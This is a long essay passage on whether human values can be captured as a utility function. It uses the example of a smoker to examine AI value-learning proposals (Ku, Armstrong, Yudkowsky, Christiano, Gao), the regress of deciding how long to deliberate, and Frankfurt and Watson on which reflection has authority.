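These functions all need numbers that somebody already has, and observing the smoker's behaviour is not enough to find them. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute about a co-written paper proving that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from her behaviour. The smoker's behaviour fits both a rational person who loves cigarettes and an irrational one who values her health but keeps failing to protect it. An observer has to add an assumption to choose between these explanations.

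June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to state such assumptions precisely enough for a computer to apply them. Ku wrote it as a program, in a language based on set theory, and assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. Given those inputs, the program would handle the smoker's brain in four steps:

1. It looks for a decision algorithm, made up of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them, whose structure matches the causal processes in her brain. It favours algorithms that summarise her behaviour briefly and make her look coherent and rational.
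2. It works out what the beliefs and preferences are about, starting with her sense data and building up through logical and causal combinations.
3. It identifies her higher-order decision criteria, which are the standards she uses to decide what to value or how to decide.
4. It simulates many ways in which her thinking could continue and combines the values she reaches. Continuations count for more if they satisfy her criteria better and do not change her values for unrelated reasons.

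For example, suppose the smoker's main criterion is to trust conclusions she reaches when sober and well informed. In one continuation, she reads about smoking for a month and gives cigarettes a value of 0. In another, she thinks about it half-heartedly and settles on 0.5. In a third, she makes friends with heavy smokers, stops thinking about it and settles on 1. If the three get weights of 6, 3 and 1, and the program takes a weighted average, the value of a cigarette is (6 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.25.

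Ku first tried to extract people's criteria and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. Simulating continuations is also risky, because a simulated smoker could drift until she was effectively somebody else. To prevent this, Ku requires that her values not change for unrelated reasons, a condition Ku calls agential identity. One reader asked how the program could recognise such distortions, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. This definition is clear, but it depends heavily on the criteria. If the smoker has no view on whether nostalgia is a good reason to smoke, a change that comes from nostalgia counts as a distortion by default.

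Another reader found a problem with how the program combined different people's values. The program ranked outcomes without measuring how much better one was than another, so it could not compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this problem by asking people to rank lotteries, and Ku agreed to adopt their solution.

Ku deliberately leaves the program to find what standards people have, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and particular judgements support one another. The program might not find anything so orderly. If Byrnes is right that people evaluate cravings by the same process they use to evaluate sandwiches, the smoker's brain might contain no distinct set of higher-order criteria. The program could still attribute some to her if they gave the shortest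 and most charitable summary of what she does. In that case, the standards that decide between her possible futures would depend partly on how Ku balances brevity against charity. No one can yet check what the program would produce, because it is written for an infinitely powerful computer and is hard to test on a real one. Ku wrote automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the simpler ones.

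### Combining the preferences a person already has

Armstrong also builds on people's mental processes, but starts with partial preferences, which are much smaller than a whole decision algorithm. A partial preference is a judgement that one situation is better than another, made within a person's mental model of some small part of the world. In an example from the Future of Life Institute interview, someone going to see a film would like a particular friend to come. Their mental model contains the film, themselves and the friend's presence or absence, and most of the universe could be different without affecting the judgement.

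This is surprisingly hard to define formally. *Toy model piece #4* describes an early attempt that divides each world into foreground variables x and background variables y. A person who prefers x₁ to x₂ then ranks the world (x₁, y) above (x₂, y) for every possible y. Armstrong came to regard this definition as a failure, and it does seem too strong, because the smoker who prefers a cigarette to gum would have to prefer it even in a room full of leaking gas.

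Armstrong would collect partial preferences from the answers people would give to brief hypothetical questions that do not put them in an unusual state of mind. A long conversation could create new preferences, especially if the questioner had an interest in the result. This rule protects the smoker from manipulation, but it also excludes most of her deliberation. If she would turn against cigarettes only after three hours of argument, the data would not include that conclusion. Armstrong also limits preferences of the form "if I hear a convincing argument for quitting, I want to want to quit", because they could let long arguments back in.

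The next step is to group similar partial preferences, extend them to situations the person has not considered, and weight them by their strength. By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world, which produces compromises between them. Preferences about what kind of person to be seem more fragile, so Armstrong combines them with a "smooth minimum", which stays close to the lowest score. Suppose the smoker wants to be both a devoted mother and an independent woman. A life that scores 9 for one and 1 for the other has the same sum as a life that scores 5 for each, but the second life does far better under the smooth minimum because its lowest score is 5 rather than 1.

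Her judgements about her own preferences then change the weights. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes the procedure as top-down, with the judgements at each level altering how the AI combines those below. Suppose the relief of a cigarette has a weight of 5, and health and money count against it with weights of 3 and 1. Smoking wins by 1. If the smoker's wish not to be ruled by her craving is weak, it might reduce the weight of relief by 10%, to 4.5, and smoking would still win. If the wish is strong enough to reduce that weight by more than 20%, to below 4, abstaining wins. Like Stanovich, Armstrong does not give the highest level automatic authority, so a vague wish to be better need not override a strong love or craving.

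Armstrong accepts that human preferences are far from being a utility function but wants to construct one anyway, mainly for stability. Suppose someone prefers cherry pie to chocolate mousse, maple pie to cherry pie, and mousse to maple pie. If she starts with the mousse, she will trade it for the cherry pie and then for the maple pie, at which point she may notice the circle and stop. If she starts with the cherry pie, she will stop at the mousse, so her final dessert depends on which one she was given first. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that preferences without a utility function tend to drift in this way, and that people will push themselves towards utility functions as they get better at changing their own minds. On this view, constructing a good function now would be safer than leaving the result to accident. Armstrong also thinks utility functions are easier to transfer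 to a new agent or situation than other kinds of goal.

The argument is more persuasive about desserts than about deliberation. When the smoker changes her mind because she has understood something, she would not call the change in her preferences drift. A function constructed this evening by Armstrong's method would fix her current weights, and an AI that maximised it would have no reason to respect the conclusions she reaches next year, except where her current preferences favoured doing so. A fixed function can accommodate some kinds of growth. If she already wants to quit if smoking is shortening her life, she can learn that it is and change her conclusion without changing the function. For deeper changes, Armstrong suggests treating continued moral learning as something people value for its own sake and will give up some efficiency to keep, but leaves open how to build this into the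 function.

Armstrong acknowledges that other parts of the method are missing too. To find partial preferences, an AI would have to know which patterns in a brain stand for "cigarette" or "healthy". Armstrong would test such interpretations by whether they predict events outside the brain. For example, a pattern that supposedly stands for hunger should predict eating. But knowing what a concept refers to in everyday life doesn't determine how to extend it to unfamiliar cases. One critic values the existence of positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve this problem. Armstrong's top-down procedure also can't handle preferences that refer to themselves, such as "give less weight to all simple principles", which is itself a simple principle, because it requires each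 judgement to concern only those below it.

### Defining utility as the conclusion of deliberation

Armstrong distrusts long reflection because it could lead people far from what they now care about, but other writers rely on it. The philosophical precedent is Richard Arneson's idea of ideally considered preferences, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as an account of welfare. These are the preferences a person would have if she deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no mistakes in reasoning. They are hard to work out from her present preferences and circumstances, so a proposal for AI must specify an idealisation procedure, meaning a way of improving someone's thinking whose result is taken to represent what she values.

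In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI alignment, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. If someone asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should hand him box B because he would want that box if he knew. The smoker's case is harder, since more knowledge might not be enough to settle what she wants. Yudkowsky warned that extrapolation might be unpredictable (which he called spread), contradict itself (muddle), or lead to a conclusion that would be hard to explain to the person as she is now (distance).

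Yudkowsky's inputs are the minds of everyone alive and a description of how to improve them. The description is in ordinary language, so a programmer would have to decide what "thought faster" means for a brain. The result may not be a utility function. Yudkowsky guessed that the AI should look for an outcome acceptable across the whole range of what people might come to want, without trying to maximise anything. That outcome might not be anyone's first choice.

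In 2012, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to turn this kind of idea into a mathematical definition, under the name indirect normativity. The definition combines a precise mathematical description of one person's brain with a description of a simulated environment where that person has as much time and computing power as they need. There they can think, run experiments and build tools, and eventually they write down a utility function. Christiano defines U, the function the AI should maximise, as whatever they write.

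U has a definite value even if nobody runs this simulation, provided that the deliberation would finish. An AI could reason about that value as mathematicians reason about a digit of π that no one has calculated. It might be confident that the person would not conclude that torture is good, long before it could tell what they would conclude about cigarettes. The inputs are the brain, the environment and the instructions. The deliberation settles everything about values, including how to weigh a craving against a wish to be rid of it. In Christiano's function, unlike Jeffrey's table, deliberation produces the numbers and need not be among the things they measure. The two approaches can be combined, since the simulated person could decide that people's thoughts matter and write down a function whose domain includes them.

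Leo Gao, who also works on alignment, goes a step further and lets deliberation change the method of deliberating. Gao calls the process HRH, which stands for "Humans Reflecting on HRH". In each round, a person considers the utility function from the previous round along with new information about the world. After thinking for a while, they produce an improved function and an improved process for the next round. In symbols,

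(Uₙ₊₁, Rₙ₊₁) = Rₙ(Uₙ, Iₙ),

where Uₙ is the utility function after n rounds, Rₙ is the process that carries out the next round, and Iₙ is the new information. In the first round, the smoker might spend a week alone, lower the value of cigarettes, and notice that she keeps avoiding the subject of her father, who also smoked. She could then specify that the next round should include a conversation with her brother. That conversation might lead her to change both the value of cigarettes and the rules for the round after.

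Gao argues that HRH is the best reflection process people could achieve, up to constant factors such as the time it takes to set up. Gao reasons that anyone who could devise a better process, or find a better person to do the reflecting, could also do so inside HRH and adopt the change for the next round. This shows that HRH can imitate any improvement its participants would think of and recognise, but not that they would recognise the right ones. A smoker who is fond of excuses could adopt a worse process and then use it to choose the next one. Gao accepts that HRH might not converge on human values and that nobody knows how to build it. Someone would also have to choose the first process, R₀, and have the authority to do so.

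Gao points to a further complication when the people reflecting can act on the world. If the smoker only thinks, her conclusion depends on her starting point and how she reflects. If she can also interview doctors or try a month without cigarettes, it depends on what happens to her as well, so the definition no longer determines a single utility function in advance.

One commenter objected that even a superintelligent AI could only predict what such a process would conclude. Maximising its best prediction would mean maximising a stand-in for people's values, and the outcomes that score highest on a stand-in are often those where it is most wrong. The commenter concluded that no AI should maximise utility until the reflection had finished, which may never happen. Gao agreed that in practice an AI should pursue such a prediction only mildly, but would prefer an AI that treats the final result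 as an unknown quantity and tries to maximise that quantity itself. An AI unsure what the smoker would conclude would then have a reason to avoid doing anything she might later regret, such as letting her lungs deteriorate while she made up her mind.

Another commenter questioned the assumption that each round should end with a utility function. People who reflected for long enough might decide that something else would represent their values better. Gao's process could allow for this by letting participants change the form of the answer as well as its content. But an AI designed to maximise a utility function might then be unable to use the answer.

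## The regress of deciding how much to deliberate

Christiano's and Gao's procedures give people as much time to think as they need. In ordinary life, thinking takes time and effort, so a smoker who wants to choose well also has to decide how long to spend choosing. Thinking about that takes more time and effort, and she can ask whether this further thinking is worthwhile.

Suppose she wants help with quitting and can either buy nicotine gum or enrol on a course. The gum is worth 5 to her. The course is worth 8 if it suits her and 0 if it doesn't, and she considers these equally likely. If she chooses at once, she should take the gum, because the course is worth only 4 on average. But she could first spend an evening going over her past attempts to quit, which would tell her whether the course suits her. She would then take the course if it does and the gum if it doesn't, for an expected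 value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. If she values the lost evening at 1, she ends up with 5.5 on average, which is more than the 5 she gets by choosing at once.

But she had to do a calculation to find this out. If the calculation costs another 0.6, her total is 4.9, and she should have bought the gum at once. It would have been better still to spend the evening thinking without first calculating whether to, but she couldn't have known that without the calculation.

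Whether she should work it out is a further decision of the same kind, and sometimes she should. Suppose the evening of thinking will lower her payoff by either 0.5 or 3.5, with equal probability. The average loss is 2, which is more than the 1.5 she can expect to gain, so if she knows nothing more she should buy the gum and get 5. If she learns the loss beforehand, she gets 6 when it is small and 5 when it is large, or 5.5 on average. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.5. But discovering this takes a longer calculation than before, which also lowers her payoff. People do stop somewhere in daily life, and in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop.

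### When thinking is free

If thinking cost nothing, the smoker could think about everything without losing by it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967 for information about the world. If someone can learn something for free before choosing, her expected utility cannot fall, because whatever she learns, she can still make the choice she would have made without it. If a stands for an option and s for what she learns,

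E[maxₐ E(u(a) | s)] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a)].

In the example, the left side is 6.5 and the right side is 5. The two sides are equal when nothing she might learn would change her choice.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions for this guarantee. The information must be free, the person's choice must not affect the probabilities of the states she is learning about, and her probabilities must be well behaved over infinitely many possibilities. She must also expect to choose later as she now thinks she should. A smoker might break this last condition if reading about cigarettes gives her a craving that overrides her plans. The guarantee can also fail when other people react to what she learns, as when an insurer raises her premium after a lung scan.

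London and Mohseni prove a parallel theorem for people who are unsure of their own values. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. Dividing it looks like a pure conflict until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. They had treated "divide the orange" as one option when it contained several, some much better for both of them than others.

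For one person, the theorem starts with the option A that she ranks highest, which has utility U₀(A). Refining her values means dividing A into two more specific options and working out their utilities, u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability that A would turn out to be the first of these if she chose A without distinguishing them. The theorem assumes that:

- her current utility for A equals the average she expects to assign it after refinement, so that U₀(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂];
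- she thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ differ;
- q lies strictly between 0 and 1;
- refinement is free.

After refining A, she can choose the better of the two specific options. The larger of two different numbers always exceeds their weighted average, so E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀(A). Suppose quitting is worth 5 to the smoker, and she divides it into quitting alone and quitting with her sister. She expects that on reflection one will be worth 7 and the other 3, but doesn't yet know which. With q = 0.5, the average is still 5, but she can expect to get 7.

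The first assumption fails for a smoker who expects reflection to make quitting look worse overall. If she trusts her reflection, she should lower her estimate of its value now, and the assumption will hold again. But if she expects an evening of thought to produce only excuses, she has no reason to lower her estimate, and the theorem doesn't apply. She has to trust the process before the theorem gives her a reason to deliberate, which raises a separate question about which deliberation has authority.

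The theorem also takes u₁ and u₂ as given. It can use her probabilities for the possible results of reflection to give her a reason to reflect, but it doesn't explain the thinking that leads her to value quitting with her sister at 7 rather than 3. London and Mohseni model only how a person makes the commitments she already endorses more precise, and set aside experiences that transform her preferences. Their model covers a smoker who works out what she wants from quitting, but not one who comes to care about her health for the first time.

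A further theorem deducts a fixed amount for each refinement. If the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next gain is at least as large as the deduction. With gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and a deduction of 0.6, she should refine twice, for a net gain of (2 − 0.6) + (1 − 0.6) = 1.8. This rule deducts nothing for estimating the gains. If she has to estimate each gain just before deciding whether to pursue it, she makes three estimates, the last of which shows that she should stop. Deducting 0.5 for each estimate reduces her net gain to 0.3, and deducting 0.6 reduces it to zero.

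### The regress in economics

Expected utility theory implies that someone who bets on a remote digit of π should compute the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize is worth. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed this out in 1967 and asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox.

In a 1996 survey of the problem, the economist John Conlisk wrote P for a decision and F(P) for the larger problem that includes the time and effort of solving P. Solving F(P) also takes time and effort, so an economist who counts all of it has to go on to F(F(P)), and so on. For the smoker, P is the choice between the gum and the course, F(P) adds the choice of whether to spend an evening thinking about it, and F(F(P)) adds the choice of whether to spend time deciding that.

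The blog post *Cognitive Economics* notes that deciding how long to spend on a decision is almost always strictly harder than making the decision. To solve P without further thought, the smoker only has to compare 5 with 4, but to solve F(P), she also has to consider what she might learn and what she would do in each case. Conlisk suggested that economists should in practice stop at F(P), because the higher problems are too convoluted to describe anyone's behaviour. This is reasonable advice for building models, but it doesn't explain why someone who finds P too hard should be able to solve F(P).

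An infinite series of problems may still be harmless. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls a regress harmless if every level above a certain point recommends the same decision, and vicious if the recommendations never settle. To show that optimising can lead to a vicious regress, Mongin simplifies a model that he and Bernard Walliser published in 1988. In this version, a firm's best level of production depends on the wage, e:

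1. At level 1, the firm looks for a rule r that gives the most profitable level of production for each wage. It maximises U(e, r(e)).
2. The firm has to pay programmers to work out the rule. At level 2, it therefore maximises U(e, r(e)) − C₁(e, r), where C₁ is the cost of the rule.
3. Solving the level 2 problem has its own cost, which the firm takes into account only at level 3, and so on.

Mongin assumes that a rule with more distinct decisions costs more. The regress then converges only if the best rule at level 1 prescribes the same production at every wage.

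A smoker can face the same problem. Suppose her best rule is to chew gum on calm evenings and phone a friend on tense ones. Keeping two responses in mind takes effort. On a calm evening, the simpler rule "always chew gum" would give the same result with less effort, as would "always phone a friend" on a tense one. At level 2, she therefore switches to whichever simple rule suits the evening. But choosing a rule to suit the evening is itself a rule with two possible results, so she has the same reason to replace it at level 3, and again at every level after that.

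The result depends on the cost assumption, and Mongin acknowledges that the regress would change completely if e did not affect the costs at every level. If all simple rules cost the same, the smoker does the same thing on any given evening at every level, and only the rule behind the action keeps changing. The model is therefore a better objection to the idea that people choose their rules by optimising than to using a utility function to predict what they do.

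Mongin argues that the regress is a problem for the claim that people optimise, even though nobody reasons through infinitely many levels. In his view, an economist who says people optimise only up to some level n has given up the claim that they really optimise. If the economist says instead that people also optimise at higher levels without realising it, the costs of deliberating at those levels have to be well defined, and the theory faces the regress again.

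### Closing the hierarchy

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the economist has to climb the levels but the person doesn't. Imagine someone who can take $100 or choose an option that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. In principle she has all the information she needs, but she doesn't know what it implies, so to her the payoff is uncertain. She could write a program to test the number, or buy a book of algorithms to help her write the program. Lipman's aim is to describe all such options together with everything she is unsure about:

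1. Start with a set of actions, D₀, and a set of states, S₀, that represents her uncertainty. Some states may be logically impossible, such as one in which a prime number isn't prime. A utility function u₀ gives her perception of how good each action would be in each state.
2. Add every procedure that uses computation to learn about S₀ before choosing an action. This gives a larger set of options, D₁.
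3. She may not know how costly or reliable these procedures are. Add a new set of states, S₁, to represent this uncertainty, and extend the utility function to the new options without changing her view of the old ones.
4. Add the procedures that learn about S₀ and S₁ together, which gives D₂, and continue in the same way.

The hierarchy closes if it reaches a fixed point, where another round would add no new options. Combining all the finite levels, D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, is not generally enough to reach one. The combined set makes possible a procedure that investigates something new at level 0, then level 1, then level 2, and so on without end. No finite level contains this procedure, so the combined set doesn't either.

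Combining the finite levels is enough if every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of her uncertainty, and the number of steps has a finite limit. It is also enough if she has nothing new to be unsure about after some level, but Lipman considers this assumption far too strong because her new uncertainty represents the limits of her rationality.

Without these restrictions, Lipman continues the hierarchy through the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the finite numbers. He proves that a long enough hierarchy always reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can use. Without such a limit, there would always be more procedures than states to describe her uncertainty about them.

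At the fixed point, the options include every way of thinking about the options, and Lipman assumes the person picks whichever seems best to her. The smoker might perceive buying the gum at once as worth 5, thinking first as worth 5.5, and working out whether to think as worth 4.9, so she spends the evening thinking. She doesn't need to calculate the 5.5, because the model takes her perceptions as given.

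This stops the regress, and the utility function determines her choice, but only because something else has already given her a sense of what thinking is worth. If she had perceived it as worth 4, she would have bought the gum, and that would have been optimal in the model too. Lipman acknowledges that the proof shows that suitable options, states and utilities exist, but not how to construct them or how a person's perceptions arise from her circumstances. Some uncertainty also remains, since no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

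A related regress arises when people are unsure how to evaluate their options, unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, proves that under certain conditions this hierarchy converges on a definite value for each of a finite set of acts. As in Lipman's construction, weaker conditions are enough if the hierarchy continues into the transfinite. The smoker would still need some view at each level about how to evaluate her options before the hierarchy could converge on a value for quitting.

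### Stopping by rule or feeling

The smoker could also stop deliberating because she follows a rule that she didn't choose by optimising. Under Herbert Simon's satisficing rule, a person sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it. The smoker might enrol on the first course that costs under £100 and is held near her home. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed ending the regress this way.

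In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) doubts that satisficing helps. A satisficer has to decide what standard to set, when to change it, and in what order to look at options, and people can deliberate about all of these. The smoker might spend a week wondering whether £100 is the right limit. Satisficing ends the regress only if she takes the limit from habit or from somebody else.

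A habit can do better than first calculating whether to think. If she always spends one evening thinking about a treatment before paying for it, she gets 5.5 in the example, more than the calculation would give her. But the same habit would lose her money and sleep if all the treatments were nearly the same. Her utility function can measure how well the habit serves her, but it does not determine when she stops thinking. The same is true of a routine Mongin mentions, optimising up to some level and then keeping the answer. This ends the regress, but perhaps very inefficiently, and nobody has optimised the choice of level.

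Thorstad proposes judging each decision separately. Spending the evening thinking was rational, because the smoker could expect to gain 1.5 and lose only 1. Giving up 0.6 to work out whether to do so was irrational, because it could raise her expected value by only 0.5, from 5 to 5.5. Neither verdict requires solving the whole hierarchy. Thorstad adds that people may face only the first few levels, since they may be unable to deliberate at higher ones.

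This is a plausible account of when stopping is rational, but it doesn't explain how people actually stop. For that, Thorstad points to feelings that arise while people think, such as ease or doubt. The smoker may stop when she feels sure, without forming any belief about her own thinking. Such feelings are a form of metacognition that takes little effort, and they end the regress because she reacts to them without deliberating about them. The utility function leaves them out unless someone adds them to its domain, and even then it doesn't explain why she feels sure after one evening rather than three.

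### Learning when to stop

Griffiths, Lieder and their colleagues have tried to explain how people come to think for roughly the right amount of time. Their approach, resource-rational analysis, treats human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a paper about reasoning in language models, says the approach reinterprets bounded rationality as optimality under constraints rather than a departure from optimality. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) explains that the agent's utility function explicitly includes a penalty for thinking.

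*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a simple formula for the value of thinking a little longer:

mVOC(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ.

Here sₜ is the agent's state after t units of thought, V(sₜ) is the expected utility of stopping with the best option found so far, and κ is the utility lost by thinking for another unit. The agent should keep thinking if the result is positive. For the smoker, with one evening as the unit, the result is 6.5 − 5 − 1 = 0.5.

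The utility function settles how much the smoker should deliberate, as long as finding the expectation takes no effort. But the formula is a version of Conlisk's F(P), and if she has to work to calculate the expectation, she must also decide how much to deliberate about that calculation, which restarts the regress. An observer can still use the formula to judge how well she allocates her thinking, without assuming that she calculates anything.

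In 2017, Lieder and Griffiths modelled a way to avoid the calculation. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, they treated the choice between ways of thinking as a contextual bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards and learns which tend to do well in which situations. The smoker might learn that careful comparison usually helps when she is choosing a treatment, and that a quick guess is good enough for a flavour of gum. The next time she needs a treatment, she can start comparing without first calculating that the comparison is worth 0.5.

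Learning of this kind can be slow. In the example, an evening of thought leaves her 2 better off if she discovers that the course suits her (8 − 5 − 1) and 1 worse off if she discovers that it doesn't. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. After nine decisions, the standard error of her average would be 1.5 / √9 = 0.5, as large as the benefit she is trying to detect. She would need 36 decisions in all to halve the standard error. People choose snacks often enough to learn from the results, but hardly anyone tries to quit smoking 36 times. Conlisk similarly argued that people would adapt towards the best amount of thinking only under delicate conditions, including a long series of problems that all call for the same amount.

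Recent work on AI systems also suggests that fixing the amount of thinking in advance isn't enough. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, often continue longer than is useful. *MetaCtrl* (2026) treats this as a failure to allocate resources rationally, and notes that the problem alone is limited evidence of how much computation a particular model will need. It proposes a controller that allocates computation during the reasoning. This is close to a metacognitive architecture, since the control is separate from the reasoner. But if the controller had to reason at length about whether each step was worthwhile, it would use the same kind of computation it was meant to save.

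Difficulty is also a poor guide to when to stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, which compares how people and reasoning models allocate their effort, distinguishes noticing that a problem is hard from expecting further work to help. The smoker may find a decision hard because she still has useful things to consider, or because she has considered everything and is going over the same points again. She should continue only in the first case, so a good learned rule would have to respond to her progress.

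Learning has its own settings, such as how much weight to give the latest result and how often to try a different way of thinking. If the smoker chose these by optimising, the regress would start again. Evolution could have supplied them, because natural selection can favour people who stop deliberating at a good time, without anyone deciding when that is. But selection favours whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce, which may differ from what the smoker values, and cigarettes are too recent to have affected it much. Lipman also notes that evolutionary models must assume something about how agents behave before selection can begin.

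Changing the stakes can show how closely the point at which someone stops deliberating depends on her utility function. Suppose the effort of an evening's thought lowers the smoker's utility by 2. At the original stakes, thinking would improve her choice by only 1.5, so she shouldn't do it. If the gum is now worth 10 and the course 16 or 0, the improvement would be 3, so she should. If she applies the formula, she changes her behaviour at once. If she has a fixed habit, she doesn't change it, and if she has a learned rule, she changes her behaviour only if she has learned to respond to the stakes or gets enough practice at the new ones. Lee and Daunizeau's volunteers took longer over choices with real consequences, which is evidence against a completely fixed habit. It doesn't show that they calculated the value of thinking, since a learned rule could have the same effect. A utility function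 that included the effort of thinking might therefore predict when the smoker stops, even if she stops because of a rule she learned years ago.

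## The regress of deciding which deliberation counts

Suppose the smoker has a year off and thinking takes her no effort. She no longer has to decide when to stop thinking, but her deliberations may still lead to different conclusions. During a quiet month by the sea, she concludes that she should quit. During an equally thoughtful month among old friends who smoke, she concludes that a slightly shorter life with cigarettes would suit her better. She could spend a third month comparing the two conclusions, but she would need a reason to trust that month more than the others.

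If someone defines her utility function as the one she would settle on after reflection, she has to specify which reflection counts, so she faces the same problem. Philosophers first worked through this problem in the 1970s as an objection to Frankfurt.

### Watson's objection to Frankfurt

Frankfurt held that a desire is truly a person's own if she has a second-order volition in its favour, meaning that she wants it to move her to act. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, meaning that she doesn't care which of them wins. Second-order volitions are desires too, so adding them to a conflict only adds more competing desires. A smoker might want her concern for her lungs to prevail, but also want her love of smoking with friends to prevail, because she admires people who don't fuss about their health. If she doesn't care which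 of these volitions wins, they don't settle which desire is her own. A third-order volition could favour one of them, but she might not care whether that volition wins either.

Frankfurt had anticipated this difficulty in 1971, when he wrote that there is no theoretical limit to the number of levels, and that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. He argued that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask at any of them.

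Watson replied that if a decisive commitment is just a refusal to go any higher, the stopping place is arbitrary. If the commitment does give a desire authority, the level at which it is made doesn't matter. The smoker could commit herself directly to quitting, without forming any opinion about her desires. Watson thinks people usually do something like this. They ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and the reasons that favour quitting are also reasons to want to act on the desire to quit. If so, the smoker's second-order volition results from her evaluation of smoking, and she could have preferences of her own before examining any of her desires.

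For Watson, a person's own point of view consists of her values, the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. She can reject any of them, but only by relying on others. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no point of view left to judge from. She therefore has to rely on some values, but this doesn't determine which ones. Watson also allows that a person may have conflicts she can't resolve.

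The condition about cool moments also favours one kind of deliberation over others. Watson notes that some desires colour a person's judgement only while she has them. At midnight, the smoker may sincerely judge that a cigarette is worth the risk, and at breakfast she may regret having thought so. Trusting her judgement at breakfast seems sensible when nicotine is involved. But someone who calmly decides to leave her husband, then changes her mind in tears, might reasonably trust the judgement she made in tears. A utility function can record the values she would state at a chosen moment, but it can't justify choosing that moment, because she would have stated different values at another.

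### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt (2005) still thought of reflection as stepping back. On his account, people divide their consciousness so that they can observe their own feelings, approve or disapprove of them, and form "supervisory" desires about them. This explains how the smoker can come to have an opinion of her craving, but not why her supervisory desire should prevail over it. Frankfurt had already made two further attempts to explain that, which Peeters reconstructs in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (2016).

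In 1988, Frankfurt compared reflection to arithmetic. Suppose the smoker works out that she spent £3,650 on cigarettes last year, checks the sum and gets the same answer. She could check again, but stopping here isn't arbitrary, because her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Frankfurt thought that a person can similarly stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict or doubt and expects none. She then decides in favour of a desire, and the decision makes it fully her own.

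The comparison works less well for values than for sums. Repeated calculations are reassuring because a sum has a right answer and independent mistakes are unlikely to agree. But the smoker's reflections might agree only because they all start from the same upbringing or dependence on nicotine. She would then have reason to expect no further conflict, but not to think that her conclusion deserved authority. The comparison also does not help in the case of the two months, where her reflections disagree.

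A decision can also hide a conflict instead of settling it. Peeters recounts Velleman's use of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman argued that trying to disown the hatred made him ill, and that Frankfurt was in effect prescribing this as a cure. Frankfurt replied that repression makes a desire unconscious, whereas a person can reject a desire while remaining fully aware of it. The distinction is fair, but the smoker who says her craving is no part of her may not know whether she is rejecting it or repressing it.

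In 1992, Frankfurt tried again with the idea of satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no tendency or inclination to change her condition. This stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of an inclination, not a further attitude that she would also have to endorse. But a smoker who has failed to quit six times may have no inclination left to try, and she would seem as satisfied as someone who has thought carefully and decided that smoking is worth it. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring the lack of inclination to result from the person's appreciation of her condition. That brings the question back, because someone has to decide how good her appreciation must be.

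Peeters accepts that both replies end the regress but argues that neither gives a good account of what it is to be a person. Satisfaction, in particular, fits badly with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. Rostbøll, in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, traces the problem to Frankfurt's early theory, which leaves unclear whether freedom is the ability to avoid something or satisfaction with it. The smoker who has stopped trying to quit may be free only in the second sense. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, blames Frankfurt's reliance on the person's own attitudes to her desires and proposes an objective test. Such a test might distinguish the resigned smoker from the convinced one, but a smoker could still ask why it should decide which desires are hers.

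### Choosing an idealisation procedure

Proposals that define a person's values by idealising her have the same difficulty on a larger scale. On this view, something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after some idealisation procedure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had found the view attractive, examined the difficulty in a 2021 critique.

Carlsmith starts with an imaginary robot that has "maximise paperclips" written into a slot for its utility function. Its designers could make it better informed and more intelligent without changing the slot, and anyone could learn its values by reading the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, and that their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together. The process of reflection is therefore supposed to settle what their values are. Nobody can require it to preserve their true values, because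 there are none beforehand to compare with the result.

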